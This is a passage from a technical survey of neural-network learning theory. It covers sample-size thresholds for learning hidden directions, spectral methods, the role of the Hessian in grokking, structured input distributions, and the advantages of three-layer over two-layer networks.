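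The *information-theoretic threshold* is the ratio below which no estimator achieves weak recovery, however much computing time it uses. The *algorithmic threshold* is the ratio at which the best known fast algorithm starts to work, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm works below it. The *network threshold* is the ratio at which gradient descent on a particular network starts to work, so it depends on the activation function, the loss, the width and the step size.

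The algorithmic threshold is zero for many link functions. If some transformation of the label correlates with the hidden coordinate, any fixed δ gives a constant overlap. For z³ − 3z, the thresholded-label estimator from the previous section has an overlap of about 0.16 with d/10 examples, whatever d is. Link functions that are even have positive thresholds.

### The best fast algorithm

For an even link function with one hidden coordinate z, the algorithmic threshold is given by

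$$\frac{1}{\delta_{\rm alg}} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[z^2\,|\,y] - 1\big)^2\Big].$$

The inner difference measures how much the label changes the expected value of z². In phase retrieval the label is z², so the right-hand side is $\mathbb{E}[(z^2-1)^2] = 2$ and the threshold is 1/2. The information-theoretic threshold is also 1/2, so here the best fast method needs no more examples than the best possible method. If the label shows only whether |z| is above its median, the expected value of z² is either 1.86 or 0.14, and the threshold rises to 1.36. If the label is $z^2e^{-z^2}$, the expected value of z² is 1 whatever the label's value, so the threshold is infinite, consistent with a generative exponent of 4.

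The algorithm that reaches the threshold weights each example by a function T of its label and takes the top eigenvector of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n T(y_i)\,x_ix_i^T.$$

The best weight is $T(y) = 1 - 1/\mathbb{E}[z^2|y]$, which is 1 − 1/y for phase retrieval. An example with a label near zero gets a large negative weight because its input is almost perpendicular to the hidden direction, which rules out many candidate directions. Examples with large labels get a weight of at most 1.

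The threshold is sharp because random noise spreads the eigenvalues over a range with a definite edge. When the inputs have a true variance of 1 in every direction and δ = 4, the eigenvalues of their sample covariance matrix still run from 0.25 to 2.25. If one direction instead has a true variance of 1 + s, its eigenvalue leaves this range only when s exceeds $1/\sqrt\delta = 0.5$. Below that value, the top eigenvector has no overlap with the special direction in the limit. This effect is called the *BBP transition* after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who analysed it in 2005.

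With several hidden directions, the expected value of z² becomes an r × r matrix, $C(y) = \mathbb{E}[zz^T|y]$. A single number per example is then not always enough, because one range of labels may carry information about one set of axes and another range about a tilted set. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*, analyse a method that gives each example a small matrix as its weight. They prove that the best such method starts to work at

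$$\frac{1}{\delta_{\rm alg}} = \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[(C(y)-I)\otimes(C(y)-I)\big]\Big\|,$$

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product and the norm is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Larger weight matrices do not lower this threshold. For a label equal to the sum of P squared coordinates, C(y) is (y/P)I and the formula gives P/2. Ten directions in 1,000 dimensions would then need about 5,000 examples.

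Emanuele Troiani and colleagues had already calculated this threshold for *approximate message passing*, an iterative algorithm whose progress can be predicted exactly with a short recursion. They assumed that the algorithm starts with a tiny amount of information about the subspace. Krzakala and colleagues show that the spectral method doesn't need this initial information.

The theorem assumes that C(y) stays away from zero, which excludes noiseless squares, although the formula gives the correct value for phase retrieval. It guarantees only that the estimate overlaps with some part of the relevant subspace. Other directions in the subspace may need more examples.

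### Directions that a few gradient steps cannot find

Montanari and Wang calculate a network threshold for gradient descent that reuses all n examples at every step. They first divide the relevant subspace into *hard* and *easy* directions. A set of directions is hard if the input's coordinates along it average zero once the label and the other relevant coordinates are known. The remaining directions are easy. In the earlier target $z_1 + z_2 + z_1^2 + z_2^2$, for example, the direction $z_1 + z_2$ is easy and $z_1 - z_2$ is hard. The same holds for almost any target symmetric in $z_1$ and $z_2$.

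"Hard" here means that gradient descent cannot find the direction in a fixed number of steps, not that finding it takes a lot of computing time. The reuse result of Dandi and colleagues shows that, under suitable conditions on the network, gradient descent can find all the easy directions in a few steps at any δ. Montanari and Wang prove that the overlap with the hard directions goes to zero as d grows, after any fixed number of steps, even if one combines the weights from all the steps so far.

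The proof uses *dynamical mean-field theory*, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. It replaces the n × d training problem with a few random processes that describe a typical weight and a typical example. A computer can solve their equations one training step at a time, and the amount of computation depends on the number of neurons and steps but not on n or d.

During this period, the network learns nothing about the hard directions, but with a fixed number of examples per coordinate, its weights fit the noise in the training set. The training loss therefore falls while the test loss does not.

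### Negative curvature

Once the gradient is small, further progress depends on the curvature of the training loss, described by its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. For one neuron σ(w · x) with loss ℓ, the Hessian is

$$H = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,x_ix_i^T,\qquad g_i = \ell''_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x_i)^2 + \ell'_i\,\sigma''(w\cdot x_i),$$

where ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ are the slope and curvature of the loss in the neuron's output on example i. This has the same form as the spectral method's matrix, with $g_i$ in place of $T(y_i)$. If $g_i$ tends to be lower when the hidden coordinate is large, the loss curves downward along the hidden direction u.

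Above a certain δ, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue separate from the others, and its eigenvector has a constant overlap with the hard directions. Below that δ, none of the lowest eigenvectors has such an overlap. If the separate eigenvalue is −λ and the step size is η, each step multiplies the neuron's small component along this eigenvector by 1 + ηλ, so the component grows from $1/\sqrt d$ to a constant in a number of steps proportional to log d.

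Montanari and Wang therefore describe gradient descent as a two-stage spectral method, in which the early steps determine the weights $g_i$ and the later steps find the eigenvector. Since the activation and the loss determine $g_i$, these weights are generally worse than the best choice. For example, if a neuron starts with tiny weights and its activation is quadratic near zero, gradient descent on the Huber loss weights each example by its capped label, as in the previous section. Unlike 1 − 1/y, the capped label gives little weight to examples whose labels are near zero.

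The same calculation applies to very wide networks. Their Hessian splits into one d × d block per neuron, up to corrections of order 1/m, and the network threshold is the lowest threshold among the blocks.

### One neuron on phase retrieval

To test the prediction, Montanari and Wang trained one neuron on noiseless phase retrieval in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 dimensions. The neuron used the GeLU activation tΦ(t), a smooth relative of the ReLU, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They trained it with the Huber loss for at most 1,000 steps. They ran each setting 60 times with new data and random starts, and counted a run as successful if the overlap reached 1/2.

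The success rate rose sharply from near zero to near one around δ = 6, matching the predicted threshold of about 6.0. The best algorithmic threshold is 0.5, so the neuron needs about 12 times as many examples. This ratio differs considerably between training setups.

| Method | Examples per input coordinate |
|---|---|
| Best possible estimator | 0.5 |
| Best spectral method | 0.5 |
| One GeLU neuron, started at the best spectral estimate | about 1.2 |
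| Five GeLU neurons, random start | about 3.5 |
| One neuron with a saturating quadratic activation, random start | about 3.6 |
| One GeLU neuron, random start | about 6.0 |

The saturating activation, $9(1-e^{-t^2/9})$, is close to t² for small t and levels off at 9. Its threshold also matched the prediction. Changing the activation and retuning the step size for it lowers the number of examples needed by 40%. A result stated only as "order d" does not capture this difference.

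The early steps make learning harder. For GeLU, the Hessian at the random start has an informative negative eigenvalue once δ reaches about 4.35. This threshold rises to about 5.85 after 10 steps, and extrapolating to many steps gives 6.05. At δ = 5, the informative eigenvalue is present at the start but disappears a few steps later. In moderate dimensions, where log d is small, a neuron may escape during this window, so Montanari and Wang caution that learning can begin somewhat below the predicted threshold.

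The value for five neurons comes from simulations alone, because the theory covers only one neuron or very many. It is also unclear whether the threshold keeps falling with width. When the width grew in proportion to d, from 4 neurons in 400 dimensions to 12 in 1,200, the threshold rose slightly. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (2025) studies the Hessian at the random start and finds that, with extra neurons, its transition generally happens with fewer examples. Extra neurons can also make the transition discontinuous, so that the eigenvector's overlap jumps to a positive value instead of growing from zero. According to the paper, this should help gradient descent in problems of practical size.

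### Why test error can fall late

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early, but its error on new data drops only much later. Montanari and Wang observed this in a single run with one GeLU neuron, d = 5,000 and δ = 17.5 (87,500 examples). At first, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the overlap stayed near zero. After roughly 80 steps, the overlap rose to almost 1 and the test loss fell to match the training loss. Both losses ended near 0.6 rather than zero because one GeLU neuron cannot reproduce z².

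In this account, the delay is the time the neuron takes to escape along the direction of negative curvature. The gap between the informative eigenvalue and the rest of the spectrum closes as δ falls to the threshold, so the delay should be longest just above the threshold. Runs in 5,000 dimensions with different numbers of examples agree with this prediction.

| δ | Examples | Steps before the overlap rises | Gap between test and training loss |
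|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | no rise | remains |
| 10 | 50,000 | about 300 | large, then closes |
| 15 | 75,000 | about 100 | large, then closes |
| 50 | 250,000 | few | negligible |

With δ = 50 there is little grokking, because the neuron cannot fit noise in so many examples and learns quickly. The saturating quadratic activation and the ReLU gave the same two-stage pattern. This mechanism explains grokking when a hidden direction is hard in the sense above. Grokking also occurs on sparse parities, which a later section covers.

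### Which steps have proofs

Montanari and Wang prove the formulas for the Hessian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors after any fixed number of steps. This is difficult because the weights depend on the same data that enter the Hessian. But the path of the weights over t steps fixes only a small number of linear combinations of the data, and given these, the rest of the data matrix behaves like fresh Gaussian noise. The formulas also hold in the limit of many steps, provided that the mean-field process converges.

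The link between this spectrum and learning is still heuristic. The theorem takes d to infinity first and the number of steps afterwards, but escape takes about log d steps, which grows with d. Only the simulations support the claim that gradient descent follows the negative eigenvector over this longer time. They agree well with it, but they cover one neuron, one target and dimensions up to 5,000.

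Physicists had proposed a similar mechanism earlier. According to *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020), gradient flow in phase retrieval is first drawn to a set of high-loss "threshold states" and can then escape towards lower minima. Montanari and Wang consider this picture correct, but point out that the calculations behind it are not rigorous and not exact in general, because they assume where gradient descent settles instead of tracking its path.

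Kovačević and colleagues, whose truncated quadratic appeared in the previous section, give a complete proof for one special case. They show that the matrix driving gradient flow on the correlation loss has one eigenvalue near 6 and all others near or below 2, simultaneously at every point of the sphere. The top eigenvector is always close to the hidden direction, so the flow ends up close to it too, except from a set of starting points with probability zero.

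This argument doesn't bound the time, because the error in the estimated spectrum is about $\sqrt d$ times larger than the neuron's initial overlap, so the estimate is too coarse to track the early growth. Their separate proof for the squared loss does bound the time. Both proofs require n to be at least $CM^4d$, where M is the truncation level and C is an unspecified constant, so they show that a finite δ suffices but don't locate the threshold.

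The exact formulas need stronger assumptions than results that give only a rate in powers of d. The inputs must be Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, and the number of relevant directions must stay fixed as d grows. The activation and the loss must have bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes the ReLU, although it behaves similarly in simulation. Without these bounds, the negative end of the spectrum can extend indefinitely, and no eigenvalue can separate from it. The formulas must also be solved numerically for each combination of activation, loss and step size. For the GeLU neuron, this meant drawing 900,000 random samples at every training step and searching for the critical ratio.

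### Directions learned in order of strength

Thresholds become a learning curve when the target has many directions of different strengths. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* studies noisy labels with mean

$$f_\star(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_k\,g_k(v_k\cdot x),\qquad a_k \propto k^{-\gamma},$$

where the directions $v_k$ are perpendicular and every $g_k$ is an even function with a degree-2 part. "Hierarchical" refers only to the decreasing strengths, since no term builds on another.

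For direction k, the rest of the label acts as noise. Its effect on the eigenvalues of a weighted matrix like the ones above is proportional to $a_k$, and the BBP transition requires an effect of at least about $1/\sqrt\delta$. When γ is above 1/2, direction k therefore becomes detectable at

$$\delta_k \approx k^{2\gamma}.$$

The theorem shows that the best possible estimator also needs a number of examples of this order to detect the direction. With γ = 1, detecting the 10th direction takes about 100 times as many examples as detecting the strongest.

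The error follows by counting. At ratio δ, about $\delta^{1/(2\gamma)}$ directions are detectable, and each still contributes an error of about 1/δ. The undetected directions contribute the sum of their squared strengths. Both parts are of order

$$\delta^{-1+1/(2\gamma)},$$

which is $\delta^{-1/2}$ for γ = 1. This is the same exponent that Ren and colleagues found for online SGD on a different class of link functions. Once all r directions are detectable, the error falls faster, as r/δ. If γ is below 1/2, no direction stands out enough to be found early, and the error stays of order 1 until δ is about r.

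In simulations with 2,000 input coordinates, 10 directions and γ = 1, the error changed from the slower rate to the faster one near δ = 100, as the formula predicts. In a similar experiment, eigenvalues left the main range one after another as examples were added, with each one that left corresponding to a newly found direction.

The spectral method in these experiments does not require knowing the link functions or the strengths. It weights each example by a bounded increasing function of the label, such as y/(1 + |y|), and keeps every eigenvector whose eigenvalue lies outside the bulk of the spectrum. The theorem shows that this method achieves the optimal rate for recovering the directions. A two-layer network reaches the same rate for its prediction error if half the data is used to build its first-layer weights from these eigenvectors and the other half to fit its second layer by ridge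 regression.

The spectral method differs from ordinary gradient descent, although gradient descent from small weights also multiplies each neuron by such a matrix in its early steps. The spectral method keeps the weaker directions, which fade in gradient descent if that multiplication runs for too long.

If the link function has no degree-2 part, weak directions need many more examples. For instance, when $g_k = He_4$, a bounded weight applied to the label can be expanded in powers of the small term $a_kHe_4(z_k)$. The first power has no degree-2 part, but the square does, with a strength proportional to $a_k^2$. Direction $k$ then needs $\delta_k \approx k^{4\gamma}$.

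The *noise sensitivity exponent* β is the smallest power to which the link function must be raised to have a degree-2 Hermite component, so it is 1 for z² and 2 for He₄. Approximate message passing detects direction k when the ratio of examples to dimension is about $k^{2\gamma\beta}$. Both link functions have a generative exponent of 2, so a rate expressed only in powers of d would not distinguish them.

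| Direction, γ = 1 | δ needed with β = 1 | δ needed with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

These values leave out constants. The physics calculations suggest that β does not affect what is possible with unlimited computing time. If so, there would be a growing range of δ in which the data are sufficient to identify the weaker directions but no known fast algorithm finds them. The paper presents this as an expectation rather than a theorem.

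These results take d to infinity with r fixed and only then let δ and r grow, so they do not cover targets whose number of directions grows with d. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats that case for quadratic networks with at least d neurons. It analyses the weights that minimise the training loss plus weight decay, but not how the weights change during training. With the best weight decay, the error has the same exponent as above.

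With noisy labels and too little weight decay, the error falls at this rate only at first, then rises as the network fits the noise, and peaks when n is about d². For γ = 1 and d = 1,000, the error starts rising at about 21,500 examples and peaks at about a million, again ignoring constant factors. Defilippis and colleagues derive these rates by extending the message-passing equations beyond the range where they have been proved. In their experiments, the equations predicted the error accurately, including the constants.

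## Proofs for inputs that have structure of their own

The thresholds in the previous section, like most of the earlier theorems, assume inputs that vary equally in every direction, but real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) cites estimates that the images in MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, vary in only about 15 independent ways, although each has 784 pixels. If the label depends on the few combinations of pixels that vary most, the inputs alone contain information about the relevant subspace, and a method with fixed features may be able to use it.

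### Relevant directions with extra variance

In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the *spiked-covariate model*. The label depends on d₀ directions, with d₀ much smaller than d. The input has variance r² along each of these directions and variance 1 along each of the others, with r above 1. They prove that the degree staircase for kernel ridge regression still holds, but an *effective dimension* takes the place of d:

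$$d_{\rm eff} = \max\Big(d_0,\ \frac{d}{r^2}\Big).$$

The kernel therefore learns the target's degree-ℓ piece from about $d_{\rm eff}^{\,\ell}$ examples.

The formula follows from how a rotation-invariant kernel compares inputs. The kernel depends on $x \cdot x'/d$, and a coordinate with variance $r^2$ contributes $r^2$ times as much to this inner product as one with variance 1. A degree-$k$ function of the relevant coordinates therefore gets a weight of about $(r^2/d)^k$ instead of $1/d^k$, as if the input dimension were $d/r^2$. The weight stops growing once the relevant coordinates dominate the inner product, because a fixed total weight is then split among about $d_0^k$ such functions. At that point the kernel performs as well as one that uses only the relevant coordinates.

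Ghorbani and colleagues ran simulations with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. The table uses these sizes and a target whose variance is split equally between degrees 2, 3 and 4. It shows the number of examples a kernel needs for each degree, ignoring constants.

| r² | Effective dimension | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 2 million | 270 million |
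| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,100 | 66,000 |

With 100,000 examples, the kernel should explain none of the variance in the first row, a third in the second and roughly all of it in the third.

A network's neurons can point into the relevant subspace, so the number of neurons it needs to represent the target does not depend on r. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that about d₀² neurons, or 256 here, are enough for a cubic target. Tangent features at random weights need about $d_{\rm eff}^2$ neurons, which is a million, 16,000 and 256 in the three rows. The network's advantage shrinks from a factor of about 4,000 to 64 and then disappears. These results concern only what the models can represent, not whether gradient descent finds the right weights.

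In the simulations, the kernel's error reached each step of the staircase at roughly the predicted number of examples. A network with 4,096 neurons did much better, and its error depended less on r. Ghorbani and colleagues do not explain why the network still got worse as r decreased.

Extra variance also means that random features and tangent features no longer perform equally well with equal numbers of parameters. Only about $m\,d_{\rm eff}$ of the md parameters in a tangent model with m neurons now matter. With r² = 64, the tangent model needs about 260,000 parameters to fit a cubic, while random features need about 4,100.

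The theorem lets d₀ and r² grow as powers of d. A variance ratio that stays at 2 or 3 as d grows changes only the constants. Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the idea by adding noise to images, which a later section covers.

### Training a neuron when the inputs have a spike

*Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2023) compares kernels with two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. The label is a polynomial of the input's component along one direction u, the input's variance along u is 1 + θ, and the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension d. Let p be the polynomial's degree and k its information exponent. Kernel ridge regression learns the target if and only if θ is at least of order $d^{1-1/p}$, while a two-layer network learns it if θ exceeds $d^{1-1/k}$ by a factor of some positive power of d.

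The kernel's condition agrees with an effective dimension of d/θ. A kernel then needs $(d/\theta)^p$ examples, which is at most d exactly when θ is at least $d^{1-1/p}$. The network's condition has the same form, with the lowest degree in place of the highest degree p, because once the network finds the direction, the remaining problem is one-dimensional. For the link function $He_2 + He_4$ in 1,000 dimensions, the kernel needs θ of about 180 and the network needs a little more than 32. For z³ − 3z, whose lowest and highest degrees are both 3, both thresholds are 100.

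What a network learns depends on the training method. Single-neuron proofs commonly keep the weight vector w at length 1 during training. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* that a ReLU neuron trained this way can fail to find u, even when the spike points exactly along u and the gradient is exact.

To see why, expand the squared loss:

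$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(w\cdot x)-y)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,y\big] + \text{constant}.$$

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the first term on the right is the same for every unit vector w. With a spike along u, this term grows as the neuron turns towards u, so gradient descent pushes the neuron away with a strength proportional to the overlap ρ. The second term pulls the neuron towards u with a strength proportional to $\theta^{(k-1)/2}\rho^{k-1}$. At a random start, this pull is weaker than the push as long as θ is below about $d^{(k-2)/(k-1)}$. For an information exponent of 4 in 1,000 dimensions, the neuron stays nearly perpendicular to u for θ up to about 100.

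Dividing w · x by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does, removes the push. The neuron then finds u, and the spike helps. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also multiply the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance, a step called *preconditioning*, and prove that about

$$n \approx d\,\rho_0^{-2(k-1)}$$

examples are enough. Here ρ₀ is the starting overlap after rescaling the inputs to equal variance. A spike along u raises ρ₀ from $1/\sqrt d$ to about $\sqrt{\theta/d}$, so the neuron starts as if it were in dimension d/θ.

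For k = 4, d = 1,000 and θ = 100, the bound is a million examples. Without preconditioning it is θ² times larger, or 10 billion, and for inputs without a spike it is a trillion. Comparing with the trillion exaggerates the gain, since online SGD needs only about d³, or a billion, examples on inputs without a spike.

A spike whose overlap with u is a raises ρ₀ only when θ exceeds 1/a. A spike in a random direction has an overlap of about 0.03, so θ must exceed 32. Without preconditioning, weaker spikes add the θ² penalty but do not raise ρ₀.

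### Inputs made of patterns

Inputs can have structure that barely shows up as extra variance. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) model each input as the sum of a subset of patterns from an unknown dictionary of D perpendicular patterns, as an image might contain some lines and rectangles. The label is +1 or −1 and depends only on how many of k relevant patterns are present. For example, one rule assigns +1 when more than half of them are present, and another when the number present is odd. The label therefore depends on the input through a single direction, the sum of the relevant patterns. The other patterns are background, and each occurs with probability p, independently of everything else.

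The model also requires each relevant pattern to correlate with the label by itself. Under the odd-number rule, this depends on how the inputs are distributed. When k = 3 and the three patterns occur independently with probability 1/2, no single pattern correlates with the label, because the number present is equally likely to be odd or even whether or not that pattern is there. But if the three patterns occur all together or not at all in half of the inputs, then in that half the number present is 3 or 0, and the presence of any one pattern determines the label.

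Shi and colleagues prove three theorems about this model.

A two-layer network trained by gradient descent reaches any error ε with about $k^{12}/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ neurons, or D neurons if D is larger. The theorem requires k to be at least of order log² D and p to be at least of order k²/D. Training uses the exact average loss, so the result bounds the number of neurons and steps but not the number of examples.

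**Fixed features need exponential size.** For any N bounded features chosen before seeing the data, and odd k above 3, some data distribution in the model leaves every linear predictor with a loss of at least

$$p\,\Big(1-\frac{\sqrt{2N}\,B}{2^k}\Big),$$

where B bounds the length of the coefficient vector. The proof uses distributions in which a share p of the inputs has independent patterns and odd-number labels. These labels are parities, and a modest number of fixed features cannot approximate all the possible parities at once, for the reason given earlier. The bound is weak when p is small.

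**Learning is hard without the input structure.** If every pattern occurs independently with probability 1/2, a statistical query algorithm that beats guessing even slightly needs at least $\tfrac12\binom{D}{k}^{1/3}$ queries, or a tolerance no larger than the inverse of that number. For D = 100 and k = 15, the bound is about 316,000 queries. When k grows with D, the bound grows faster than any power of D.

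The third theorem holds because the labels can be parities. Under the more-than-half rule, a relevant pattern correlates with the label even when all patterns are independent, so the task would not become hard without the input structure. The gap between the first two theorems also appears only for large k. At k = 21, ignoring constants, the width that suffices by the first theorem is above 10¹⁵, while the second gives no bound for more than about 2 × 10¹² fixed features if B = 1.

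The network succeeds in stages. In the first gradient step, its output is zero, so the component of neuron i's update along pattern j is proportional to the average of

$$y\,\phi_j\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x + b_i),$$

where φⱼ records whether pattern j is present, after centring and scaling. Whether the neuron is active depends on all D patterns and hardly at all on the few relevant ones, so the average nearly splits into the correlation between y and φⱼ times the fraction of inputs that activate the neuron. The correlation is the same positive number for every relevant pattern and zero for every background pattern. Weight decay cancels the initial weights, and each neuron ends up pointing roughly along the sum of the relevant patterns or exactly opposite to it.

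Small errors remain along the D − k background patterns, and when an input contains many of these patterns, the errors can add up to more than the signal. The second step repeats the calculation from weights whose background components are already smaller, which shrinks the errors relative to the signal. In the remaining steps the first layer hardly moves, and the network fits a classifier on the features it has. If background patterns are rare, one step is enough, but then Shi and colleagues cannot prove an advantage over fixed features.

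They simulated the odd-number rule with D = 100, k = 5, p = 1/2 and a 300-neuron network. After one step, a classifier on the network's features was about 52% accurate, barely better than guessing. After the second step, it was about 100% accurate, and the neurons nearest the true direction had a cosine above 0.99 with it. Random features and the tangent kernel did considerably worse than the network. When the patterns were independent, all three methods performed close to chance.

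### Many noisy copies of a few hidden bits

Cornacchia and Massoulié study inputs for which the number of examples needed to learn hardly depends on d. Each input comes from N independent hidden bits $s_1,\dots,s_N$, each equal to ±1. The d observed coordinates fall into N clusters, and every coordinate in cluster i equals $s_i$ times its own random noise factor. In the simplest version, each coordinate is a copy of its cluster's bit, flipped with probability δ. The label is any function of the hidden bits, and N stays fixed as d grows.

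More coordinates make this problem easier because they add measurements of the same bits. With d = 300, N = 3 and δ = 0.2, the average of a cluster's 100 coordinates is about 0.6 or −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Anyone who knew the clusters could recover the bits from these averages almost without error.

A random neuron also starts out more correlated with the variables that determine the label. Its input depends on each hidden bit through the sum of its weights over that bit's cluster, and in this example its correlation with each bit is typically about 0.35. With 300 independent coordinates, its overlap with any one of them would be about 0.06. When the label is $s_1s_2s_3$, the average gradient for a coordinate in the first cluster depends on the product of the neuron's correlations with the other two bits. This product is now of order 1 as d grows, so the label's high degree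 no longer shrinks the gradient by a power of d.

Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that a network can learn any function of the hidden bits by taking one gradient step on the first layer and then training the second. The number of examples needed grows only as a power of log d, and this dependence comes from estimating all d coordinates of the gradient at once. The theorem requires every cluster to carry a constant share of the signal and the total signal to grow in proportion to d. For $N$ hidden bits, it also uses about $2^N$ neurons and a polynomial activation of degree at least $2^N$, which is 8 for three bits and 1,024 for ten.

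A second theorem covers the ReLU and much noisier copies, with δ within about $\log^2 d/\sqrt d$ of 1/2, but it requires all weights to start equal. It does not apply to the label $s_1s_2s_3$, because with equal starting weights the average gradient for that label is close to zero by symmetry.

The parity experiment therefore tests a combination that neither theorem covers. Cornacchia and Massoulié trained both layers of a 1,000-neuron ReLU network together on $s_1s_2s_3$, with fresh examples at every step, until the test error fell below 0.05. At δ = 0.2, the number of examples needed was nearly constant for large enough d. At d = 300, it rose as δ approached 1/2. Gaussian coordinates with the same mean and variance gave the same pattern.

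They also used measurements of gene activity in about 12,000 single blood cells, where the activity of many genes rises and falls together. Reordering the genes by similarity produced visible blocks in their correlation matrix. They trained a network with 128 hidden neurons to distinguish three groups of cells (B cells, monocytes, and T and NK cells) using the d most variable genes. The curves of accuracy against the number of training cells were nearly the same for all d from 200 up. This result fits the theory but supports it only weakly. The three groups are well separated in a plot made without labels, so many other classifiers would probably do well too.

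### What decides whether kernels or networks gain

The clusters make the task easy for a kernel as well as for a network. For two inputs in the example above, $x \cdot x'/d$ is close to 0.36 if their hidden bits all agree, 0.12 if two agree, −0.12 if one agrees and −0.36 if none do. The noise around these values has a standard deviation of about 0.05 and shrinks as d grows. A rotation-invariant kernel is a function of this inner product, so it behaves almost like a kernel on the three hidden bits. It can learn their product from a number of examples that does not grow with d, if it gives weight to degree-3 terms.

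Cornacchia and Massoulié show that grouping coordinates by their pairwise covariance finds the clusters even without labels, using about $16\log d/(1-2\delta)^4$ examples, or around 700 in this case. Their theorem shows that gradient descent can exploit the clusters, but not that a network has an advantage there, and their experiments do not include a kernel.

In the dictionary model, the same kind of calculation favours the network. Relevant patterns that tend to occur together add variance along their sum. If k = 5 and the relevant patterns occur all together or not at all in half of the inputs, the variance along their sum is three times that of a background pattern. This ratio is at most k when relevant and background patterns are equally common, but a kernel would need a ratio of order D to get close to a small effective dimension. The network's first gradient step instead uses the correlation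 between each relevant pattern and the label, which is of order 1.

A kernel benefits when the relevant directions have a large share of the input's variance, whatever function of those directions the label is. A network also benefits if its training takes account of the covariance, but it can learn the directions even when the spike in variance is weak or absent, provided some low-degree part of the label correlates with them. The network's advantage over the kernel is largest when the label has such a part and the spike is small, and it disappears when the variance already singles out the relevant subspace.

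Extra variance can also hurt a kernel. Suppose the 16 high-variance directions in the first example have variance 640 and the label depends only on one of the other directions. The average squared length of an input rises by a factor of 11, from 1,024 to about 11,000. An ordinary coordinate's share of the inner product falls by the same factor, so the kernel gives a quadratic function of the relevant coordinate about 120 times less weight than it would with equal variance in all directions.

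## Analyses of networks with more than two layers

In the models so far, the label depends on linear coordinates of the input. A first-layer neuron can select only this kind of coordinate, because its output changes only along its weight vector. The second layer must then express the label as a weighted sum of the first-layer neurons' outputs.

Learning with a two-layer network becomes difficult when the label is a nonlinear function of a quantity that is itself nonlinear in the input. Take y = g(q(x)), where q(x) = xᵀAx and the matrix A has full rank. The label depends on every input direction, so there is no small subspace to find. If g is a cubic, the label has degree 6 in the input. In a three-layer network, neurons in the second hidden layer receive weighted sums of first-layer features, and such a sum can approximate q(x). Training can align one of these neurons with q, just as it aligns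 a first-layer neuron with an input direction. The last layer then only has to fit g, a function of one number.

In 2023, Eshaan Nichani, Zihao Wang and their co-authors gave the first guarantees that gradient descent can do this for such targets. They froze the first layer at random weights, took one gradient step on the second layer and then fitted the last. They first showed that about d⁴ examples are enough, and a follow-up lowered this to about d². The matrix A has about d²/2 free entries, so no method could do much better for a general A.

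Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, train the first layer as well. This saves data when the nonlinear quantity depends on fewer than d directions.

### A target with two levels

Their target is

$$f_\star(x) = g(h(x)),\qquad h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i\,P(v_i\cdot x),$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, P is a polynomial of degree k, and the number of directions D grows as $d^\varepsilon$ with ε between 0 and 1. Unlike in the hierarchical multi-index models above, one nonlinear function here feeds another.

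In the main example, g = tanh, P = He₂ + He₃ and D = √d, or about 32 directions when d = 1,000. Since h is a sum of many independent terms, it is close to normal, and tanh(h) can be expanded in Hermite polynomials of h. The first component is proportional to h and has degrees 2 and 3 in the input. The next is proportional to He₃(h), which has lowest degree 6 in the input because h has lowest degree 2.

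Counting unknowns gives the number of examples each learner needs. A kernel needs about d² examples for the quadratic part of h and d³ for the cubic part. A two-layer network first finds the D directions, which takes about $d^{1.5}$ examples because they amount to dD numbers. Its second layer then works like a random-features model in 32 variables instead of 1,000. It needs $D^j$ examples to fit a degree-j piece, which is $d^{1.5}$ for all of h and d³ for the degree-6 piece. A three-layer network finds the directions from the same number of examples. Its second layer then learns h, a cubic in 32 variables, from another $d^{1.5}$ examples, and its last layer fits the tanh.

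| Examples, d = 1,000 | Kernel | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 ($d^{1.5}$) | nothing | the part proportional to h | the whole function |
| 1 million (d²) | the quadratic part of h | the part proportional to h | the whole function |
| 1 billion (d³) | the part proportional to h | also the degree-6 piece | the whole function |

The third layer improves accuracy only to a limited extent in this example. The part of tanh(h) proportional to h accounts for at least 64% of the variance, which is the value for an infinitely steep tanh. A two-layer network with 32,000 examples therefore has an error of at most 36% of the variance.

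Targets with more levels of features have more sample-size thresholds. Suppose a target computes about $d^{1/4}$ intermediate features from 32 linear coordinates, then one final feature from the intermediate ones, using cubic polynomials at both steps. Dandi and colleagues expect a network to learn the linear coordinates at $d^{1.5}$ examples and the intermediate features at $d^{1.75}$, or about 180,000 when $d = 1000$. The final feature needs only $d^{0.75}$ examples, so the network can learn it as soon as it has learned the intermediate ones.

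### The three-layer theorem

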